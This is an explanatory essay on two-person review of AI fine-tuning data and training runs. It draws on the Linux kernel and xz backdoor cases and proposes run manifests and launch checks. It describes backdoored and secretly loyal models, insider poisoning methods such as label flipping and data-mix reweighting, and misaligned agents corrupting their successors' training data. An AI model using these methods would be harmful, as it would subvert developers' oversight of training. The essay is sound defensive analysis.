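# Multi-party review of fine-tuning datasets and post-training runs

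## What post-training review covers and whom it guards against

Multi-party review of post-training is a safeguard against one person, or one AI agent, secretly changing an AI model's values. At a company that uses it, nobody can change the data, scoring or settings that shape the model's behaviour until somebody else has examined and approved the change. Software engineers already work this way with code, and so do some older professions that handle dangerous or valuable things. Review is harder for model training because the material to approve can run to a million documents, and reading them does not reliably show what a model will learn from them.

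In pretraining, a company trains a neural network to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, until the network can plausibly continue almost any document. The resulting language model has plenty of knowledge but no settled character, and it will continue a racist pamphlet as readily as a chemistry lesson. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests, and treats people and causes in a particular way.

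### Where one change can enter a run

A post-training run begins from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). Often a single line in a settings file names the checkpoint, and anyone who can edit that line or replace the checkpoint file can choose which weights the run starts from. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned version separately and puts it in place of the legitimate one. They worry less about direct edits to the weights, because weights set to zero are easy to spot and random noise sharply raises the model's error, which engineers would notice against their logs; a competently made substitute need not show either sign.

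Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next, in which the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. Employees, contractors and, increasingly, other AI models write these examples. An insider with permission to edit the files can slip in tampered examples, such as a few thousand ordinary-looking answers that treat one politician slightly more kindly than the politician's rivals. The insider can also tamper with the dataset indirectly. If an AI model writes the examples, adding one sentence to that model's instructions affects everything it writes, and if a program filters them, a small change to the program alters which examples are kept.

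Preference data comes next. People or AI models compare two responses to the same prompt and label one as better. The company uses these labels to train the assistant directly, or to train a reward model, a second network that learns to predict such labels and gives each response a score. An attacker can corrupt this data just by flipping labels. The text of both responses may be fine, and the bias in which responses win shows only across many pairs.

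In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks instead of imitating examples. Each training environment supplies a task, the tools for it and scoring code. The reward may come from that code, a reward model or another AI acting as grader, and it makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. An AI grader usually follows written instructions, and someone who adds a clause to them can bias thousands of scores. A reviewer who searches the files for examples of bad behaviour will find none, because the model produces the behaviour itself during the run.

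Review also covers the run configuration, which specifies the checkpoint, the datasets and their proportions (the data mix), the weight of each reward, and the number of steps. Suppose a dataset with a mild slant that everyone knows about and accepts makes up 1% of the mix. An engineer could raise its share to 10% without changing any of the approved files, and in a run of the same length the model would see the slanted material ten times as often.

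Post-training review mainly covers these inputs. It does not cover the pretraining text or the standing instructions a company gives a finished chatbot, although a single edit to those instructions can also do damage, as xAI found in 2025 with its chatbot Grok.

### Secret loyalty, open bias and backdoors

The change that most worries researchers in this area is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, when nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state, or an executive at the company that trained the model. The definition excludes disclosed loyalties, such as when a developer states in its model spec, the document that sets out how its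 model should behave, that the model will recommend the developer's own products. People could then object or buy elsewhere.

In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compare a secretly loyal AI system to a spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. They worry mostly about a later stage, when armies and governments run on AI systems and a hidden loyalty could help a handful of people seize power. But they argue that prevention should happen much earlier, inside the AI company, because a secretly loyal model that helps build its successors can pass the loyalty on.

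Open political bias is an easier problem. Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the least concerning way to subvert a model, since the slant appears whenever anyone asks about the topic and evaluators can find it by prompting repeatedly. People will disagree about what counts as neutral, but they can all see the behaviour in question.

A backdoor is harder to find. It is a trained link between a trigger and a harmful response. For example, the model might write code with a security hole when the prompt mentions a certain year. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the response in advance, and the model behaves normally without the trigger. According to the essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an attacker who wants a secret loyalty instead specifies a goal ("advance this person's interests") and leaves the model to work out how to serve it. The model then has to identify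 whom it serves, recognise an opportunity and assess the risk of getting caught.

Reviewers of training data can look for insecure code, but it is much less clear what to look for when the model will choose the harmful act later. However, the same essay argues that a goal that holds up across many situations probably takes more training data to instil than a reflex does, which would give reviewers more to find. I find this plausible only as a default. The essay treats the amount of data needed as an open empirical question and cites experiments in which innocuous-looking data produced an attitude in a model.

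In practice the categories overlap. Some secret loyalties stay inactive until someone enters a password, while others need no password because the model pursues its hidden goal all the time, using its full understanding of the situation. Davidson, in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, lists the second kind among the three most concerning attacks. The loyalties researchers have built so far are more limited. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used supervised fine-tuning to make a model loyal to one particular politician. When a user seemed to hold extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even through political violence or sabotage. With everyone else it behaved as a standard helpful assistant.

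Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of their day lacked the situational awareness and agency for the broader, scheming kind of secret loyalty. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated. A secretly loyal model would need to hide misaligned goals and recognise when someone is testing it. Models are getting better at both, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety group Apollo Research.

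### Who the insider is

Outsiders can attack pretraining by planting text on the web, but they cannot control whether it survives the company's filters or influences the model as they hoped. Post-training data is mostly private, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attack on it generally needs inside access, though they note that users can game the thumbs-up buttons some companies use to collect feedback. Insiders can also make an attack more effective by studying the filters and writing examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web data because they expect attacks to come from the internet rather than from their own staff.

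The clearest threat is an employee with legitimate access and a bad motive, such as a grievance, a cause or payment from a foreign intelligence service. Junior engineers handle the data and the training code every day with little oversight. Executives can override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Forethought's 2025 report ranks senior insiders as the top threat, while Banerjee and Aarne think that nation-states are the most likely attackers and insiders only moderately likely ones. For post-training, the two views are closer than they look, because a state that wants to change private data needs either a recruit or a login. But under Forethought's ranking, a review rule that the chief executive can waive exempts the person it may most need to constrain.

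A company's systems treat someone with a stolen login as an insider. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined operation in which Chinese intelligence tricks several engineers at an AI company into giving up their credentials. Background checks would not stop this, since the engineers are honest. Requiring a second approver might, provided the thief doesn't also have that person's login.

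The newest insider is the AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. By November the figure was above 90%, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. Across the leading companies, agents also generate and filter training data and supply reward signals. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent doing this work could corrupt its successor's reward models, preference data or post-training data, passing on its misalignment.

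An agent can be dangerous here without having bad goals of its own. In April 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judged that it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed, because it took so much technical work. They expected automation to remove that obstacle, because an executive could have AI systems do all of the work, with few human developers left to see it. The protection had come largely from the number of people involved, and nobody had designed it. People now do only a small share of the oversight. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them.

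### Two-person approval

Two-person approval deliberately restores some of that protection. Under this rule, no change takes effect until someone other than its author has approved it. Armed forces have long applied a version of the rule to nuclear weapons, so that no soldier is ever alone with the means to use one, and banks split a vault's combination between two employees. In software, the practice grew out of quality control, with programmers reading one another's code to catch mistakes. The tools that store code later came to enforce this by blocking each change from being merged until a colleague had approved it.

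A lone attacker facing such a rule must recruit or fool the approver, or bypass the system. Forethought's 2025 report recommends that several people review all code used to develop a model, and that different teams control different stages of the work. Banerjee and Aarne extend the idea to data, calling for multi-party authorisation of any change to a training dataset and of updates to the filters that screen it. Both reports acknowledge that such measures slow people down. Forethought adds that the less burdensome a safeguard is, the harder it will be for a leader to justify removing it.

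The rule is harder to apply to data than to code. A code change is often short enough to read in full, and it specifies what the computer will do. A dataset may contain far too many examples to read, and the examples don't specify how the model will generalise from them.

In two hypothetical cases, a company plans to fine-tune a model on a dataset of 1,000,000 examples, some of which an insider has altered. One reader spending a minute on each example would need more than 2,000 eight-hour days to review them all. The insider has altered 250 examples (0.025%) in case A and 30,000 (3%) in case B.

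Both cases are hypothetical. The number in case A matches an experiment, cited by Banerjee and Aarne, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of several sizes. In case B, the attacker wants a broader change in behavior than a fixed response to a trigger, and needs more data to achieve it. The figure of 30,000 is a round number, not based on any measurement. In both cases, the altered examples are scattered randomly through the dataset, and the approver does not know whether there are any or how many.

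## How open-source code review failed against patient insiders

AI companies keep their training data and any disputes about it private, so the best public evidence on whether a second reviewer stops a determined attacker comes from open-source software. Proposed changes, reviews and disputes there stay in searchable public archives for years. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately faulty changes to the Linux kernel to see whether reviewers would notice. Between 2021 and 2024 an attacker spent more than two years earning trust within xz, a small software project, and then put a backdoor in it. (In ordinary software a backdoor is a hidden way into a computer.) The xz attacker succeeded mostly by avoiding review, and the Minnesota researchers had less success against review than they first reported.

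### The Minnesota patches

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. It has more than 28 million lines of code, and over 22,000 people have contributed to it. Anyone can propose a change, or patch, by emailing it to the developers responsible for the relevant part of the kernel. These developers, called maintainers, read the patch and decide whether to apply it.

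Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, tried to show that sabotage can pass this process. They define a hypocrite commit as a small patch that fixes a minor fault and in doing so completes a serious one. (A commit is a change recorded in a project's history.) Many security holes need several conditions to hold at once in different parts of a program, and a large program has many places where all but one already hold. A few sensible-looking lines can supply the last condition, and a reviewer who checks only those lines sees a repair. Honest programmers also do this by accident, and Wu and Lu describe a one-line fix that created a security hole which stayed in the kernel for five years.

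The researchers prepared three patches, each changing fewer than five lines, and emailed them to maintainers under false identities in August 2020. One researcher had found suitable places in the code for them within a week. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would reveal the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one. Wu and Lu (2020) wrote in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that in all three cases the maintainers confirmed they would not go ahead with the patches. This account suggests that reviewers had approved all three sabotaged patches.

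The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a committee of kernel developers, published a very different account in May 2021. *Trust and the Linux kernel*, by Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who sat on the board, goes through it patch by patch. The researchers had sent four patches for the study. They had misunderstood the code in one of them, so their intended sabotage was a valid change, and maintainers accepted it. Developers later removed it because it had been submitted under a false name. A maintainer rejected another patch immediately. Maintainers recognised that the remaining two were wrong and suggested better solutions; one sender ignored the suggestions and the other apologised. A fifth patch, meant as a genuine fix, went out under the name James Bond from a machine set up for the study, and nobody took it up.

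The board concluded that developers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch (quoted in Sharma, *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*). The university accepted this. Lu confirmed the board's findings, apart from one missing email address, in an email to which the kernel developer Kees Cook (2021) replied. Lu counted four patches, of which "one is valid".

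On the board's account, then, no reviewer approved working sabotage. But three bad patches are a tiny sample, and in his own slides Kroah-Hartman follows "Our development model works!" with "We got lucky". Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a report by the news site LWN that the maintainers did not always reject the patches because of the planted flaw. A reviewer who turns down a patch for another reason might have accepted a tidier version.

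The kernel's record with honest mistakes is better evidence. Wu and Lu collected memory errors of one common type, dating from January 2015 to August 2020, and compared the number that maintainers blocked with the number that got into the kernel:

catch rate = blocked / (blocked + merged)

The reviewers' estimated recall, the share of bad changes they catch, was 56.6% overall and 19.4% for errors that depended on the timing of several processes running at once. Wu and Lu call this estimate an upper bound, because the kernel surely contains errors that nobody has found. That bound may not hold, since the researchers may also have missed some of the errors that maintainers blocked.

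On 6 April 2021 Aditya Pakki, also at Minnesota, posted another faulty patch. One developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after, LWN reported. Kroah-Hartman thought it was a new round of the experiment, told the senders to stop and asked his colleagues to reject everything from the university. The board soon judged that these patches were poor but submitted in good faith. By then the suspicion had prompted a second review of 435 changes that the kernel had accepted from Minnesota, with 95 developers helping, by Kroah-Hartman's count. They found that 349 were correct, 39 needed new fixes and 25 had already been repaired by later changes.

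So at least 64 changes, about 15%, had passed review with mistakes in them. Cook distinguishes these unintentional flaws from the planted ones. A saboteur who could imitate the unintentional flaws would have reasonable odds of passing review, and could try again with a different patch if the first was rejected.

Wu and Lu withdrew their paper on 26 April 2021 and admitted in the withdrawal letter that they had studied the kernel community without appropriate consent (Wu and Lu, 2021). They explained in an open letter, reproduced in a post on AskWoody, that they had not asked for permission because maintainers would then have been on the lookout. An AI company can avoid this dilemma by telling its reviewers that it will test them, without saying when.

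Geert Uytterhoeven, a kernel developer, doubted that banning one university would achieve much, because other people might be doing the same thing with worse intentions. He thought only reviewing patches before applying them helped, though he left open whether anyone could trust the reviewers.

### The xz backdoor

xz compresses files, and many Linux systems depend on it. Lasse Collin designed the file format with some help in the 2000s, and by 2021 he was maintaining the software as an unpaid hobby. On several popular versions of Linux, including Debian and Fedora, the program that handles remote logins also loads xz's code. Whoever controlled xz could therefore get into a great many servers.

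In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Russ Cox reconstructed the attacker's approach from public archives. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. More patches followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect. In April 2022, a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that patches waited for years, and later that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin, the maintainer, replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. A "Dennis Ens" then suggested that he hand over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer already. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake accounts, because many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

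At the end of 2022 Jia Tan started merging changes directly. The Intercept (2024) noted that Jia Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. In March 2023 Jia Tan also used the role to publish a release for the first time and to arrange to receive bug reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source software. In July Jia Tan disabled one feature during those tests, and in January 2024 moved the project's web page to a site the attacker controlled. Some of these steps may have been innocent in themselves, as Cox says of the July change, but they left one person with power over the code, the releases and a channel for warnings.

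The attack itself began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan hid malicious code in some of the sample files that xz uses to test decompression. According to a long-standing note in the project, people had made many of these files by hand, byte by byte, so no more readable source existed. Reviewers therefore had good reason not to expect to understand them.

The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a package for Linux distributors. It included a script that put the backdoor into the finished software. The script was not in the project's public code repository, so even a full review of the code there would not have found it. Release packages often contain extra files of this kind, so the difference did not look suspicious.

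In early March, a memory-checking tool began reporting errors in xz on Red Hat's systems. Jia Tan posted a supposed fix, which Cox calls a misdirection, and then replaced the doctored test files. Jia Tan said that the originals had come from random data on a personal machine and that the new ones used a fixed seed so that other people could reproduce them, which sounds like conscientious maintenance.

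Collin was still reviewing some of the changes. In June 2023 he merged two patches from "Hans Jansen", another name with no other trace online, that later turned out to be groundwork for the backdoor. The project's history also lists Collin as the committer of a February 2024 change whose subtle typo disabled a security feature. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo, though the attacker might have forged the entry. So xz did sometimes have a second reviewer, but that did not stop the attack. No second person had to review the test files or the release package.

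Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the xz backdoor while investigating a performance problem, not while reviewing xz. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described noticing over several weeks that remote logins on Debian's development version were using a lot of processing power. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the fault to xz. By the time he made the backdoor public on 29 March, five weeks after the first malicious release, it had already reached Debian's development versions and a Fedora beta.

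In *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, the security writer Bruce Schneier stresses that the world avoided a catastrophe only because a volunteer stumbled on the backdoor. A more efficient version might not have slowed anything down. The attacker may also have been in a hurry, because another project was about to make a change that would have cut xz off from the login program. Digital signatures, which certify who produced a file, offered no protection. On the day of the disclosure, Anthony Liguori (2024) warned on the same mailing list that the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key.

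### What open-source projects have changed

Arch Linux and Haiku, two operating systems that distribute xz, reacted within days by building it from the public repository instead of the release package. Linux kernel developers had already adopted rules for academic researchers after the Minnesota affair. The rules let researchers experiment on developers only if the developers opt in, and they require research patches to explain how the researchers found the problem, why the change is correct and how they tested it.

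In *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, Filippo Valsorda (2025) looked for the original cause of 18 incidents. Five began with phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a login. Another five came from automated processes on the code-hosting site GitHub that ran with high privileges on material from strangers. In two cases, including xz, and possibly a third, someone had handed control to the attacker.

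Against phishing, he recommends login methods such as passkeys, which a fake website cannot capture. Some package registries also let projects publish with short-lived credentials, so thieves have less to steal. His answer to handovers is "don't do that", and he concedes that this leads back to the decades-old problem of how to sustain open-source maintainers.

Checking releases against their source is also unfinished, and Valsorda expects it to be a long time before systems automatically detect a package that does not match. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) aims to catch backdoors both when someone submits a change and when a project publishes a release. It attributes the defeat of known attempts on widely used projects to "luck and manual review". Projects now have better defences against stolen logins than they did in 2024, but there is much less progress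 to report against patient contributors who do good work before they attack.

### Weaknesses that training data shares with code

Trust probably builds up inside an AI company much as it did in the xz project. An engineer who has delivered clean datasets for two years will tend to get lighter review than a newcomer, and may become the person who approves other people's data. Although that record is real evidence of competence, it is weak evidence of loyalty, because a foreign intelligence service can have someone do two years of honest work before attacking. When Wu and Lu reported their findings, kernel developers replied that they built their community on trust and would not assume that some contributors were malicious. Many research teams would probably say the same about their colleagues.

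AI agents could earn trust in the same way and much faster. A company might let an agent merge its own work after thousands of good changes, and a misaligned agent would lose little by waiting. The xz case suggests that promotion should never remove the need for a second approver, for people or for agents. It also suggests that whoever owns a dataset should not control the filters that screen it or be the only one to receive the warnings.

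Overload is a problem for dataset review too. Willy Tarreau (2021), another kernel developer, wrote that everyone had always known more reviewers would help, but nobody had the time. The kernel took in almost 80,000 changes in 2021, more than 200 a day. An AI company can pay its reviewers, which Collin's project could not, but a dataset of a million examples would overwhelm even a paid team, and overloaded reviewers come to approve by habit.

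Most fine-tuning examples are plain text, so they look less opaque than xz's test files. But a post-training run may also use a starting checkpoint and a reward model, which consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line. Examples written by another AI model are less opaque than that, but a reviewer who can read each answer still can't tell what instructions produced it. If the author says that a new batch is the same as the old one with a fixed seed, the reviewer has about as much evidence as Collin did, unless someone reruns the generating program and compares the results.

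Fine-tuning data has a gap much like the one between the xz repository and the released package. After a reviewer approves the data files, programs deduplicate, filter, reformat and mix them to produce the examples that the model trains on. An insider could tamper with the data during any of these steps. A run manifest, which identifies every input to a training run, makes it possible to notice such tampering.

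### Where the comparison breaks down

The kernel maintainers could work out why a patch was wrong and explain it in an email, and any colleague could check their reasoning. Reviewers of training data usually cannot do this, because an example's effect depends on the model and on all the other examples. In case B, a reviewer could understand every word of one of the 30,000 altered examples and still be unable to show that anything was wrong with it.

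For that reason, the kernel's 56.6% is not a sound estimate of the share of tampered examples a reviewer would catch. Reviewers might catch a larger share of crude tampering, such as answers containing obviously insecure code, but could miss nearly all examples with a subtle slant, even with unlimited time.

Data reviewers do have one advantage, because an attacker usually needs many examples to change a model's behaviour, whereas a kernel saboteur needs only a few lines of code. Even case A has 250 examples, and recognising one could start an investigation that finds the rest.

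Damage is harder to undo in a model than in source code. After the Minnesota affair, developers listed the university's changes, reversed the bad ones and replaced them with correct fixes. Kroah-Hartman calls this proof that people can "go back in time and audit code based on new information". A company with good records could likewise find every example that one employee had touched, but deleting those examples would not remove their influence from a model that had already trained on them. The dependable remedy is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the tampering, which could be expensive if the company finds out late.

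Reproducible builds give open-source developers a promising defence against the packaging trick. If the same source always produces exactly the same package, anyone can rebuild it and compare. This is mostly impractical for a large training run. Repeating the run costs about as much as the original, and small differences in how thousands of chips order their arithmetic can lead to different weights, so a mismatch would not prove tampering.

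The programs that filter and mix a dataset, however, are ordinary software, and engineers can usually write them so that the same inputs give identical output. A second team could then rebuild the final training files from the approved sources and check that they match. This check would catch something like the xz script, but not bad examples in the approved sources. A perfect rebuild of xz would likewise have included its doctored test files.

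A company also has no equivalent of Freund. He had no position in the xz project but could investigate without permission because the code and the packages were public. Users of an AI model may notice odd behaviour, but they cannot open the fine-tuning data to find the cause. The company would have to give that access to staff on unrelated teams or to outside auditors. Even then, they might have no warning sign like the slow logins Freund noticed, since a tampered example takes no longer to train on than a sound one of the same length.

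### Known employees and the threat of punishment

The most obvious counterargument is that a company knows who works for it. In open source, few contributors cryptographically sign their changes, and an account's owner can even claim someone else's past work. Jia Tan, Jigar Kumar, Dennis Ens and Hans Jansen could all have been one person. A company interviews and pays its staff, and can make sure that the author and the approver are different people. It can also dismiss a saboteur or call the police. An attacker inside a company therefore risks losing their career or going to prison, which is probably the best reason to expect two-person approval to work better there than it did for xz.

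However, the threat of punishment only works if the company detects the tampering and identifies the right person. Freund thought Jia Tan was more likely a culprit than the victim of a serious break-in, because the committer had been discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists (quoted in Delalande, 2024). An insider who kept quiet would leave investigators with less evidence and could blame a stolen password. That excuse would be believable, since phishing was behind five of Valsorda's 18 incidents.

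The kernel developers' ban on the Minnesota researchers was slow to change much, even though the researchers were using their real names and a university address. In November 2021 a professor asked to resume sending patches, and Kroah-Hartman and Cook refused. But patches started coming from the university again in December, and in January developers noticed that these patches were wrong. In February the university admitted that it had never held the training it had promised. It didn't bring in a kernel developer to help until April 2022, almost a year after the advisory board had recommended that someone experienced review its patches before they went out.

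These people were careless but meant no harm, and they had a strong interest in regaining the developers' trust. Punishment would deter a foreign agent less if the agent planned to leave the country. An engineer who plants a secret loyalty on the chief executive's orders has even less to fear from the company, because the chief executive would decide the punishment.

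## Recording exactly what the reviewers approve

Reviewers can approve a training run only if somebody can tell them exactly what will go into it, and companies sometimes lose track of that by accident. Anthropic reported in the 2025 system card (published safety report) for Claude Opus 4 that early versions of the model would often carry out clearly harmful instructions in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of a conversation. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts, though it did not think this was the sole cause. The company found the omission while investigating bad behaviour, but an insider's change to the training data might not cause any noticeable bad behaviour.

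A run manifest, which lists every input to the run, can expose this kind of discrepancy before training starts. The reviewers approve the manifest, and software then compares it with what the run is about to load.

### What the manifest contains

Most inputs are too big to copy into the manifest, so it identifies them by hash. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash, and the same file always gives the same hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first one's hash.

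The manifest gives the name and hash of each dataset. In cases A and B, if the insider alters the examples after approval, the hash will no longer match, whether the insider changed one example or 30,000. If the insider altered them before approval, the hash will match, so someone still has to judge the contents.

Each dataset also needs a provenance record, which shows where the data came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and time of collection for web data, and the name of the generating model for every AI-written example. They call recording the model's name critical, because a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits even when the text is unrelated to them. This happens mainly when both models derive from the same base model. The record should also include the instructions that the generating model received. Banerjee and Aarne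 want extra scrutiny of data bought from outside suppliers, though they think suppliers still lack good ways to prove that nobody has tampered with it.

The next record is the transformation log, which covers the programs that deduplicate, filter and reformat the data. It lists each program's version, settings, and input and output file hashes. The output hash of one step should equal the input hash of the next, so a mismatch shows where someone inserted a different file. This closes the gap between source and finished package that the xz attacker exploited.

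The data mix takes only a few lines, with one weight per dataset. For reinforcement learning, the manifest needs the hash of each environment's tasks and scoring code, the hash of any reward model, the version and exact instructions of any AI grader, and the weight of each reward. It should also specify which parts of a response each grader receives.

The manifest records the starting checkpoint's hash and links to the manifest of the run that produced it, so a reviewer can trace the model's history back to pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed, hashed checkpoints the most promising defence against a model swap.

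A random seed is a number that fixes a program's "random" choices, such as the order of the examples, and anyone repeating the run will need it. An author who can choose the seed could try hundreds and keep the most useful one, so the training platform should draw it. The last items to record are the version of the training code and the software around it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a similar list, which also includes library versions, the type of chip and the hashes of the files the run produces. The paper does not list reward code or grader instructions, and it is a position paper without test results.

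The author of a change should not write the manifest. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that hashes the model, dataset and settings engineers submit, runs the training and signs the record itself. The records and the approved data then belong in write-once storage, where people can add files but not alter or delete them. Banerjee and Aarne also want copies in several locations and regular re-hashing to detect corruption. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) protects such records with trusted hardware, which can certify what software it is running, and with logs that make later edits detectable.

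### Showing a data change to a reviewer

A new hash tells a reviewer that a dataset has changed but not how. Before approving, the reviewer needs a summary of the difference from the last approved version:

- the number of examples added, removed and edited, with links to the text
- the share of the data from each source and generating model, before and after
- the share on each topic, before and after
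- the change in how often the run will use each dataset
- the author's stated purpose

The reviewer can check the rest of the submission against its stated purpose. If an author says that a change improves answers about Python, but the summary lists 300 new examples about a national election, the reviewer can ask why they are there. The comparison should also include the previous production run. If someone forgets a dataset while drafting the manifest, as may have happened with Claude Opus 4, the run will match its manifest, and only the comparison with the earlier run will show that the dataset is missing.

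The software should compare individual examples by hash, so that reordering a file does not look like a million edits. Authors should submit reformatting separately from content changes. Otherwise someone could add a space to every example and hide 30,000 real edits among the trivial ones.

Topic summaries will not catch everything. In case A, the altered examples are too few to change any topic's percentage noticeably. In case B, the insider could keep every example on its original topic and change only the slant. A list of edits would still reveal 30,000 changed examples, but only if there is an earlier clean version to compare against, which a brand-new dataset does not have.

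The number of lines changed can badly mislead a reviewer. Suppose a run draws 4,000,000 examples in total. One engineer adds a file of 10,000 new examples to a general dataset, bringing it to 1,000,000 examples, and that dataset supplies half the run. Another engineer edits one line of the data mix, raising the weight of a 40,000-example dataset on public policy from 1% to 5%.

New file: 4,000,000 × 0.50 × (10,000 / 1,000,000) = 20,000 draws

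New weight: 4,000,000 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 160,000 draws

The one-line edit changes eight times as much of the training. The model will see each policy example five times instead of once, and 160,000 fewer draws will come from other material. An ordinary code-review tool would show 10,000 new lines for the first change and one changed line for the second, so the summary should report draws. However, draws measure only how much of the training changes, and the 250 examples in case A could plant a backdoor while accounting for very few draws.

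### The launch check

The launch check confirms that the run matches what the reviewers approved. When an engineer requests a production run, the software that assigns jobs to chips reads every input from storage and hashes it. It then compares the hashes and settings with the approved manifest, and does not start the job if anything is different, missing or extra. Tan and colleagues suggest a third outcome besides allowing and blocking, which is to quarantine an input with incomplete evidence until a person has looked at it.

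An attacker might replace a file after the check finishes but before the training program opens it. To prevent this, the storage system can file each dataset under its hash instead of a name like "latest", so that the program requests the exact contents the reviewers approved. When the run ends, the platform hashes the resulting checkpoint and adds the hash to the record. Banerjee and Aarne want someone independent to confirm before release that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint.

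Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, tested a related gate, which decides whether signed test results belong to the model a company wants to release. They tried nine manipulations and faults, such as presenting results from an older dataset or editing a failed result to a pass. A gate that checked only for valid signatures and the current policy stopped three of the nine, while one that also checked who had signed, and for which exact inputs, stopped eight. The second gate usually took less than 50 milliseconds to verify 1,000 records.

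The ninth case passed every gate because the changed input was not on the list of things to check. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then measured how common such omissions are in 714 public data projects. These projects use a tool that reruns a step only when one of its listed inputs changes. In 31% of them, the tool would at least once have reused an old result even though unlisted code or settings had changed. They examined 40 of these events by hand and confirmed a missing input in 36. In 14, the change had plausibly altered the result. One involved a rewritten system prompt for AI agents.

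Another came from the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 somebody changed one line of an evaluation script so that it set a minimum of 1 on estimated values instead of a maximum of 1. The script was not on the list, so the tool would have kept showing the old evaluation as current. The maintainers added their scripts to the list that August, and the problem did not recur in the next 141 changes.

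Public projects are probably run less carefully than a leading AI company's production systems. But an AI grader's instructions are the sort of small text file that someone forgets to list, and an insider could leave one out deliberately. Software can find many such files by following the links between pieces of code. In Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's data, this cut the share of changes with an outdated result from 3.3% to 0.4%. A stricter method is to run the job in a sealed environment that can open only the files on the manifest. If someone forgot to list an input, the job crashes, which is inconvenient but safe.

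### Inputs that change after launch

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so nobody can hash that data in advance. Reviewers can instead approve the starting checkpoint, tasks, reward and sampling settings that produce it. The platform then logs every response and its score during the run. An unexpected shift in the logged responses or scores can prompt another review, but by then the model has trained on some of the responses.

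Streamed data, such as ratings from users, keeps arriving during training. The simplest solution is for the company to collect a day's or a week's ratings, freeze them as a dataset with its own hash, and train on them only after review. The model then learns from its users a little later.

Engineers also change settings during a run, usually because training has become unstable. They can get many of these responses approved in advance by writing them as rules. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model whose pretraining anyone can check. Under a rule fixed in advance, the training program skipped five steps whenever the size of the model's updates spiked above a set threshold. This happened twice in about 81,000 steps, and nobody had to improvise. If something happens that the rules don't cover, one person should be able to pause the run alone. Resuming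 with different inputs should then require a new approved manifest that records the step at which it takes effect.

Long runs crash and restart, and each restart gives an attacker a chance to substitute a checkpoint or a setting, so the launch check should run every time. It also needs a record of where the run stopped, or the restarted run will repeat some examples and skip others. Donaghy and colleagues save a small record with the number of documents used from each source and the exact state of the random number generator. If the program discards responses that the model was still writing when the run crashed and starts them again, it loses long responses more often than short ones, and the model gradually learns from a sample that favours short answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its model, describes a token-by-token log that lets the program continue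 unfinished responses from where they stopped.

Experiments are harder to control than any of these. Researchers run many small ones, and reviewing each would stall their work. Problems arise when a successful experiment's dataset or reward code moves into production and reviewers have approved only the final step. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, reward code wrongly received the model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error had already affected two earlier models. Redwood speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel without a robust process for moving them into production, and estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set one up.

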